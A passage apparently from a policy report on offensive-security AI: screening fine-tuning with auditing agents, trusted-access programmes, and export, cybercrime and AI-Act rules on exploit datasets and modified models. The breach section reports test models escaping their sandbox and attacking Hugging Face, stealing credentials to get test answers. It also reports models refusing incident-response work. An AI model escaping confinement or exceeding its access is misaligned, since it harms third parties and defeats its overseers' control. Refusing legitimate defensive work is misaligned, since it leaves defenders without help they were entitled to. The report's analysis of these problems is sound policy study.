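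Dataset publishers can label security exercises clearly so that developers can find and exclude every copy. This helps only if developers choose to exclude them, and each has to decide before releasing a model. The UK institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the misuse risk from increasingly capable open models "persistent and irreversible."

### Screening customers' fine-tuning

A company can let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to it. The company can therefore set rules for acceptable use, inspect the data before training, test the finished model and monitor how the customer uses it. If it finds a problem at any stage, it can shut the model down.

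A set of fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's refusals even if each example looks harmless, so checking them one at a time is not enough. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior, because a customer can train the model to misbehave only under conditions that standard test questions don't meet.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run a standard set of harmful requests and adapt that set to what it found in the data. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which to block a job or have a person review it.

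The researchers collected five benign fine-tuning jobs and eight harmful ones that ordinary content filters had missed. The investigator audited each job 20 times. The table shows how many audits of harmful jobs it flagged when the researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of audits of benign jobs.

| What the investigator could use | Harmful audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to the two models | 1.4% |
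| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and an adapted set of requests | 47.7% |
| Every tool, including writing and running code | 56.2% |

Examining the data and the model together is much more informative than examining them separately, because the investigator can use the data to decide what to ask the model. Across different combinations of tools, the investigator caught each of the eight harmful jobs at least some of the time.

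The exact percentages are unreliable because each row had only 100 audits of honest jobs, so a few high scores for honest jobs can change the result substantially. At a 1% error rate, which allows one mistake, removing only the ability to write and run code reduced the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%. When the researchers allowed five mistakes, the two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%.

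A provider would also get many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, the best version would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful, so a provider could use the score to choose jobs for human review but shouldn't use it to ban customers automatically.

Some of those alarms would still be useful. Training for a legitimate purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, as happened with CyberLLMInstruct, and Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error rate to the investigator detecting such damage. A company that only wanted a better security assistant would probably want to know about the damage before its staff started using the model.

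The experiment offers little evidence about customers who want to improve a model's hacking skill. The harmful jobs were designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the benign ones covered subjects such as proteins and the Kashmiri language. The closest any came to security work was a dataset of insecure code for teaching. A testing company that uploads a thousand solved capture-the-flag challenges isn't hiding anything, so a better detector wouldn't help the provider decide whether to allow it. The provider needs a rule about who may train a model for offensive work, which means checking the customer as well as the data.

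None of these controls applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on their own machines, because the developer never sees the data or the result. Companies that offer fine-tuning of open-weight models as a service could screen their customers in the same way, but a customer who expects to fail the check can rent ordinary servers and run the training software there.

### What trusted access unlocks

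Trusted access is meant to address the problem that security requests from defenders and attackers often look the same. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) argues that, besides simply allowing or refusing a request, a provider can allow it and monitor the user, ask for proof of identity first, or refuse it and keep watching in case the user splits the task into innocent-looking pieces.

Irregular recommends asking users for more proof of legitimacy as the work becomes more specialised. Anyone can find undergraduate-level material elsewhere, so restricting it prevents little harm and annoys many people. Fewer people need expert-level help, and most of them work for known organisations that can vouch for them. A provider might also consider timing, refusing to write an exploit for a flaw announced yesterday but allowing one for an old flaw that most users have patched.

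OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company's models had improved their scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenges from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to some of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model refused legitimate security work less often and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.

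OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reduces refusals for approved users but still blocks some activities. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* lists stealing credentials, deploying malware, hiding in a network and exploiting other people's systems without permission among them.

Since August, OpenAI has offered two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Anthropic and Google have their own programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes what each offers.

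| Programme | What approved users get |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Help with reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Help with simulating attacks and building tools for authorised testers |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block |
| Google's Fairwind | The Gemini 4 Argon model without its security restrictions |

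Anthropic and OpenAI initially restricted access in different ways. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders it had selected. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from limiting what its models could do to checking who used them. OpenAI invited people to apply for access and prove their identity.

The difference had narrowed by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Daybreak Red customers, with the others due to get access over several weeks. OpenAI seems to have adopted a short list of customers for its most dangerous model and kept wider access to its other models.

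### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-6 Cyber for offensive security. The company says it trains its Cyber models to improve their specialised skills and to reduce refusals, and that this one beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, at most security tasks. In OpenAI's earlier worst-case experiment with gpt-oss, extra security training had brought almost no benefit. OpenAI evidently has better data or methods now, although a model that refuses less would also score higher on some tests without learning anything new.

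Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, though part of the increase may come from more time or computing. The Linux exploits give complete control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it.

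These numbers are why OpenAI did not offer the model to everyone. They are also why the output needs protecting as well as the model. Once a customer has used GPT-6 Cyber to write an exploit, the exploit works without the model, and OpenAI can't withdraw it by closing the customer's account.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and that the company detects misuse and blocks high-risk activity. Staying in scope matters because an agent testing one company's network could easily enter a supplier's. But this training does little to stop a user who lies about having permission, so OpenAI also has to check who its users are and what they do.

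Identity checks can fail if someone steals an approved account. The groups that used ARTEX were already stealing keys for AI services, and an account with fewer restrictions would be worth more to them. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required approved users to sign in with methods that resist phishing. This makes stolen passwords less useful, but it doesn't stop an employee from abusing access or an intruder from taking over a computer that is already signed in.

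An open-weight developer can use trusted access only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai gave its partners trusted access for about two weeks before publishing. For a closed model, the advantage of trusted access lasts until open models catch up, which the UK institute estimates takes four to seven months.

### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known example of how refusals can hinder a defender. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the models found a flaw in their isolated test environment, escaped and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test.

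The models stole cloud credentials and other internal secrets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but Hugging Face saw no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts. Its security team had to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 logs.

The team first asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for help, but they "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026). The blocked tasks involved analysing malware and the attack itself. An earlier Fortune article (2026) quotes the company's explanation that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

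The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and, The Stack reports, advised other defenders to have a capable model available.

Hugging Face, a well-known company based in New York with annual revenue of about $100 million, would presumably have passed any reasonable identity check. The refusals came from filters that looked mainly at the content of a request, and investigating an attack requires giving a model the attacker's commands and code. The five closed models that refused every proof of concept in Saebo and colleagues' tests would pose the same problem for many other security teams.

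Trusted access could have helped, because Daybreak Blue now covers investigating incidents and analysing malware. But a company has to apply before it needs the access, so that it isn't waiting for an identity check while an intruder moves through its network. Providers could make this easier by approving business customers for defensive work when they open an account.

A local model keeps working if a provider suspends the company's account or has an outage, and the logs of a break-in never leave the company. Even perfect vetting wouldn't provide these advantages, so it seems sensible for large security teams to keep an open-weight model ready even if they have trusted access. A small organisation may not have the hardware or staff to run one.

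The breach suggests that a filter needs information about the user as well as the request, but it doesn't show that closed models should drop their restrictions. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly enough to finish the investigation, and it didn't say in its account how much delay or damage the refusals caused. The same filters may have stopped attackers elsewhere, which would leave no public record.

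The attack also exposed a gap in trusted access as a safeguard. No customer could use the most capable model involved, but OpenAI's restrictions on outsiders made no difference because the danger came from the company's own testing.

### Defenders who are left out

Any system that favours approved users can leave out people who deserve access. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not have the lawyers, security department or account manager at the AI company that a large bank has. A researcher in another country may have documents that an American company's software can't check, and some honest researchers work under pseudonyms. The restriction makes these people less safe if they are waiting for approval while attackers use stolen accounts or open models.

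OpenAI says it wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", and that it should grant access through automated verification instead of having staff choose organisations one by one. This should help independent researchers with ordinary identity documents, but not people whose documents the system rejects. Automated checks also verify identity more easily than intent.

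In June, OpenAI also started letting approved security vendors use its models in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A clinic could then get help from its existing security supplier without applying to OpenAI. This is probably the most practical route for organisations that have no security staff but can afford a supplier. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits towards the cost of its models, according to its *Daybreak* page.

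Defenders without access also benefit when others repair shared software. If Mozilla fixes the 81 flaws in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people OpenAI would never approve for access. But these repairs don't fix a company's private programs or its own mistakes, such as the forgotten keys that attackers used in autumn 2026.

The attackers were finding mistakes of that kind with cheap general-purpose models, so finding them doesn't require a model like GPT-6 Cyber. Small defenders most need ordinary models to help them scan their own networks and explain the results, without making them apply for access. They would get that if developers followed Irregular's advice to reserve identity checks for specialised work. The fairness objection would then apply in full only to expert researchers who can't prove who they are. That group is smaller, but it includes people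 who find serious flaws.

Moonshot publishes its model weights, so nobody has to ask for permission. Only this approach reaches pseudonymous researchers and teams in countries that American companies won't serve. It also reaches every attacker, so it matters a lot how much skill is left in the weights. A developer that publishes weights can reduce the danger a little by removing security data, as Moonshot did, but it can't give defenders a better model than it gives attackers.

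## How laws and governments treat datasets, modified models and tools

OpenAI and Moonshot chose their own restrictions and can drop them at any time. Laws are harder to repeal, but legislators wrote many of the relevant ones before anyone had fine-tuned a model to write exploits. Each law covers a particular act, such as exporting information, supplying a criminal tool, modifying a model or developing one. Someone whose work falls outside these categories may have no specific duty.

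### Publishing and exporting

An export control requires people to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad. About 40 countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each country writes the controls into its own law. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that Britain and France got "intrusion software" added to the Wassenaar list in 2013, after repressive governments had used Western products to spy on dissidents.

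To count as intrusion software under the arrangement, a program had to be purpose-built or adapted to hide from monitoring tools or get past a computer's defences. The software also had to either extract data or change a program's normal course so that it carried out someone else's instructions. The arrangement controlled products that operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the surveillance packages that companies sell to police forces, and the "technology" for developing such software. It did not control intrusion software itself, a category that includes many exploits. A dataset that teaches exploit writing is more like the controlled technology than like a surveillance package.

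The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015. Commercial penetration-testing products would have needed licences, and so might any exploit that a researcher sent abroad or gave to a foreign national. The proposal had no exception for security research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition also covered ordinary protective software, which often hooks into other programs and changes how they run. The technology control would also have covered proofs of concept and programs that generate them automatically. University researchers worried that an exemption for published work would not protect their exchanges of unpublished findings with companies.

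The department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to change the Wassenaar text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The list now covers software specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software and exempts technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Hinck warned that legitimate tools with other uses might still fall under the control. Training data could be one example. Sending a company the details of one flaw counts as disclosing a vulnerability, but privately sending a colleague abroad 10,000 solved exploitation tasks probably doesn't.

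The United States put its version into force in 2022, with a licence exception that allows most such exports. The exception excludes exports to some foreign government users and any export where the sender has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

US export rules don't cover most of the datasets that researchers have posted online. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a "computer-readable dataset" that someone submits to reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as they intend the dataset to be made public if it is accepted.

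This puts cautious researchers in a slightly worse legal position than careless ones. A team that shares its exploits with 100 vetted people, on condition that nobody reposts them, has not published them in the legal sense and must work out whether a control applies. It will often find that it needs no licence, since much security material isn't on the control list or qualifies for an exemption. But a team that posts its exploits for everyone has nothing more to check, so the rule favours the kind of release that nobody can reverse.

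The government still controls some material after it is published, including some encryption software and files that a 3D printer or milling machine could use directly to make a gun. The gun rule suggests one way to separate a finished exploit from an explanation of how it works, which is to control only files that are ready for use. That test would fit training data poorly, because somebody still has to train a model with it. Controlling more published material would also invite a constitutional challenge, since a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

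The Biden administration took the same approach to model weights in January 2025, when it introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

China restricts publication more directly. Under regulations in force since September 2021, researchers generally may not publish details of a flaw in a network product before its maker has a remedy, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. The regulations also forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit such flaws for harmful ends. A Chinese researcher therefore has far less freedom than an American one to publish a collection of new exploits. Collections of repaired flaws, such as the CyberGym benchmark, should raise fewer problems in either country.

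### Tools made for crime

Criminal law covers tools as well as attacks. The main treaty is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined. Article 6 applies to anyone who produces, sells, obtains for use or makes available a device, including a program, "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer or sabotaging it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the official commentary on the treaty, adds that making a device available can include compiling links to it, so someone who maintains a directory of criminal tools could be liable without hosting any.

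The drafters argued at length over dual-use tools. Some wanted to cover only devices designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove exclusive design. Others wanted to cover every device and let the owner's intent decide the case. They compromised on devices designed "primarily" for crime, a limit the Council of Europe expects to exclude dual-use tools in most cases. A prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted without right and specifically intended someone to use the device for an offence.

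The treaty's drafters had viruses and programs for breaking into computers in mind, so applying the test to AI involves some guesswork. The table gives a plausible reading of its wording.

| Material | Is it a device or program? | Is it primarily for crime? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberLLMInstruct, which describes attacks without working code | Probably not | Probably not |
| The Naples group's PowerShell dataset, which includes real malware | Yes, in part | Many of the scripts were, but the collection is for research |
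| GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it | Arguably, since it runs only with other software | No |
| A modified copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertises for attacks | Arguably | Possibly |
| ARTEX, the attack tool | Yes | Its developer says it was for authorised tests |

The treaty's word "adapted" fits fine-tuning well, so an advertised attack model is the most likely of these to qualify. A prosecutor would have the same trouble as Hugging Face telling an attack model from an unrestricted one. But police can obtain messages, payment records and customer lists, which are better evidence of a seller's purpose than the model's download page.

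The treaty requires that a person intend the misuse, which protects most researchers. ARTEX's developer may have foreseen that criminals would use the program, but foreseeing misuse does not meet this requirement. The same applies to the scientists who published malware scripts for others to study.

British law is stricter in two respects. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", which includes "any program or data held in electronic form". A dataset or a file of weights fits that definition. The section also makes it an offence to supply an article while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want them to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

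A prosecutor could therefore quote a paper's ethics section as evidence of what the researchers believed. More than half of the papers in Happe and Cito's review mentioned possible misuse, but writing that criminals might misuse a tool is far from believing that they probably will. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service also tells prosecutors to consider whether people widely use the article for legitimate purposes and whether its maker developed it solely to commit offences. Both factors would favour a university's benchmark. A developer who kept supplying a tool after learning that many of its users were criminals would face a greater legal risk.

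### What protects authorised testing

Article 6 excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The Council of Europe gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies build to test their own products. A security company can therefore fine-tune a model to write exploits and use it on a client's network with the client's permission.

Article 11 of the newer UN convention on cybercrime similarly excludes any activity that "is not for the purpose of committing an offence", such as authorised testing (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025). That wording should also cover a researcher who publishes a tool for study and never tests anyone's network. The convention keeps the "primarily" test and the intent requirement, so it would treat datasets and models much as the Budapest Convention does.

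Critics are more worried about other articles. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that simulated attacks could count as hindering a computer system, and that countries might copy the offence into their laws without protecting people who test security. The offence covers only serious hindering "without right", so an owner's permission should be a good defence. The real risk is to independent researchers who examine live systems without permission. Training a model rarely involves doing that, because CTFs and copies of open-source programs run on the trainer's own machines.

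The UN cybercrime convention is almost certainly not in force yet. It needs 40 parties to take effect and is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records Azerbaijan's ratification on 15 April 2026, and Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes Viet Nam as the third country to ratify.

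### The person who fine-tunes

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

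Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B shows how far an ordinary security model falls below that line. A common estimate of training computing, in individual calculations, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained the original Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Cisco then trained it on about 5 billion more.

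- Meta's original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 calculations
- The EU threshold, a third of that: 2.4 × 10^23
- Cisco's further training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20

Cisco would have needed a thousand times as much training to become a provider under this rule. CTF-Dojo used far less training than Cisco. If its 486 recorded attempts averaged 30,000 tokens and each was used three times, the model was trained on about 44 million tokens. Alibaba had trained the original Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, roughly 800,000 times as many. CTF-Dojo's training still raised the model's score by almost half.

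Removing refusals also takes too little computing to count. Someone who doesn't know how much computing the original model took can use a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations for the most capable class of models and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The $1,200 that Vonk cites for stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards would rent an H100 processor for about 600 hours at $2 an hour. Even at its theoretical top speed, the processor would perform only about 2 × 10^21 calculations in that time.

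A determined attacker could cross the threshold with a smaller model. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. A third of that, 700,000 hours, would cost about $1.4 million at the same price. Processor hours only roughly indicate the number of calculations, but the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, with a budget in the millions, might well qualify as a provider. Such an attacker would be unlikely to submit the required paperwork to the Commission.

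According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission set the threshold high so that most people who adapt models would avoid a heavy regulatory burden, and even those who cross it mainly have to document their own changes and training data. The amount of computing is a poor measure of security risk, as CTF-Dojo shows, though a light burden makes sense for a company that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about insurance. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the act differently.

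California considered another solution in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the modified copy from causing severe harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

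SB 1047 would therefore have made somebody responsible for small modifications, at least to the largest models. Developers of open-weight models objected because they cannot control what people do with models they download. In vetoing the bill, Newsom instead argued that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. His objection applies at least as well to the European threshold for modifiers.

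### The original developer

The EU puts its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add less heavily trained models with similar capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model by simulating misuse, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

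Companies can show they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that developers must always assess. This risk covers models that make large attacks much easier for beginners or help skilled attackers do much more damage, for example by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically. Developers who sign the code agree to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. The code's suggested measures include filtering training data and giving vetted users access first, much as Moonshot and OpenAI have done.

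That commitment is hard to meet for an open-weight model. A developer can test what happens when an attacker retrains the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and hold back the weights if the result is too dangerous. But it can't promise that copies it doesn't control will keep refusing harmful requests. The guidelines assume that a developer cannot foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks, which implies that it should consider smaller modifications before release.

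The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A July 2026 law postponed other parts of the AI Act but not these powers, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

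The EU's AI Office began enforcement by requesting information from companies, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed afterwards, among other questions about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the EU to check companies' claims for itself, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what developers declare.

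Withdrawing a closed model from the market would stop Europeans from using it, but people could still use existing copies of an open-weight model after an order against it. The Commission's power to demand information about an open-weight model and evaluate it is therefore most useful before release.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so states have written their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has been in effect since January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Those earning over $500 million a year have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers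 covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack by a model counts only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This part of the definition would not cover an expert who uses a model to write one difficult exploit and directs the rest of the attack personally, however great the damage. The definition also leaves out information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This version of the marginal-risk test would exclude a working exploit that someone could download from Exploit-DB.

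SB 53 also puts no comparable duty on someone who fine-tunes a finished model with little computing. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. But a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years if enacted, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

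### Governments and open weights

In 2024 the US government considered restricting open weights but decided to monitor them instead. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended in a report for President Biden that the government collect evidence and develop the ability to respond, without immediately limiting publication.

The *Public Safety* section of NTIA's report, which covers cyberattacks, already raised the concern that fine-tuning on security tasks could help attackers who operate often enough to have plenty of data and somewhere to practise. But NTIA found the marginal risk unclear and expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other deception. It also doubted that hackers would want to spend time adapting their methods to open models.

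That last doubt now looks mistaken, given the attacks with ARTEX. NTIA was more convincing about defenders, who can keep confidential data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its breach. NTIA also argued that defenders need lawful access to models with offensive skills to imitate the attackers they expect to face.

NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk, revised in January 2025, recommends that developers identify likely misuse, measure the relevant capabilities and decide before release whether their safeguards are adequate. The revision added a section on cyber misuse, encouraged developers to compare a model's risk with that of existing tools and included advice for other companies in the supply chain. The guidance is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to stop a careless publisher.

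Government testing institutes have a similar limitation. Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute can forbid a release. They can examine a closed model before release if the developer agrees. Open-weight models are easier to test independently because the institutes can download them without permission, but by then attackers can too. The institutes can use their measurements of GLM-5.2 and its successors to warn defenders what to expect.

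The Trump administration has favoured open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to release their models and called for federal support for open models, partly so that American ones could become the international standard. It also directed CAISI to evaluate advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks. Promoting open models conflicts with limiting those risks when a model is good at writing exploits, and the plan set no capability level above which developers should keep weights private.

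The Chinese government has also promoted open models abroad while warning about them at home. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, noted that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn. Moonshot presented its removal of security data as its own decision.

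A country that acted alone to restrict open weights would mostly affect its own developers, because its residents could still download foreign models. The EU has therefore renewed its push for a global agreement. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU had failed to persuade Trump but hoped for more progress after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The open letter to EU leaders also supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, but none of these efforts currently limits what developers may publish.

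### Who has no specific duty

A researcher who publishes a training dataset usually has no duty under European or American AI law, because those laws regulate models. US export controls don't apply to a dataset once it is public, and laws against hacking tools don't apply without evidence that the researcher intended a crime or, in Britain, believed one was likely. Often only conference rules require researchers to explain the risks, and those rules don't cover someone who posts the files without submitting a paper.

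Someone who makes a small modification is in much the same position. A student who fine-tunes a model for a course and a person who removes GLM-5.3's refusals both fall far below the EU threshold. The original developer may have to consider such changes in advance, but only if its model is large or capable enough to trigger the strictest duties. Otherwise, nobody has to assess what the modified copy can do.

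Hosting platforms have general legal duties, but no specific duty to test models. The Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the site that stores it, as its provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform such as Hugging Face must provide a way to report illegal content and handle the reports it receives. This helps with models plainly being sold for crime but does little about copies modified to remove refusals, which are generally legal to share.

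Governments could fill these gaps, and the EU recently did something similar in another field. According to Mayer Brown, it has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures as well as those built to create such material, and providers have had to comply since 2 December 2026. A similar ban for hacking would be harder to write because authorised testers need models that write working exploits, whereas defenders have no use for the banned images.
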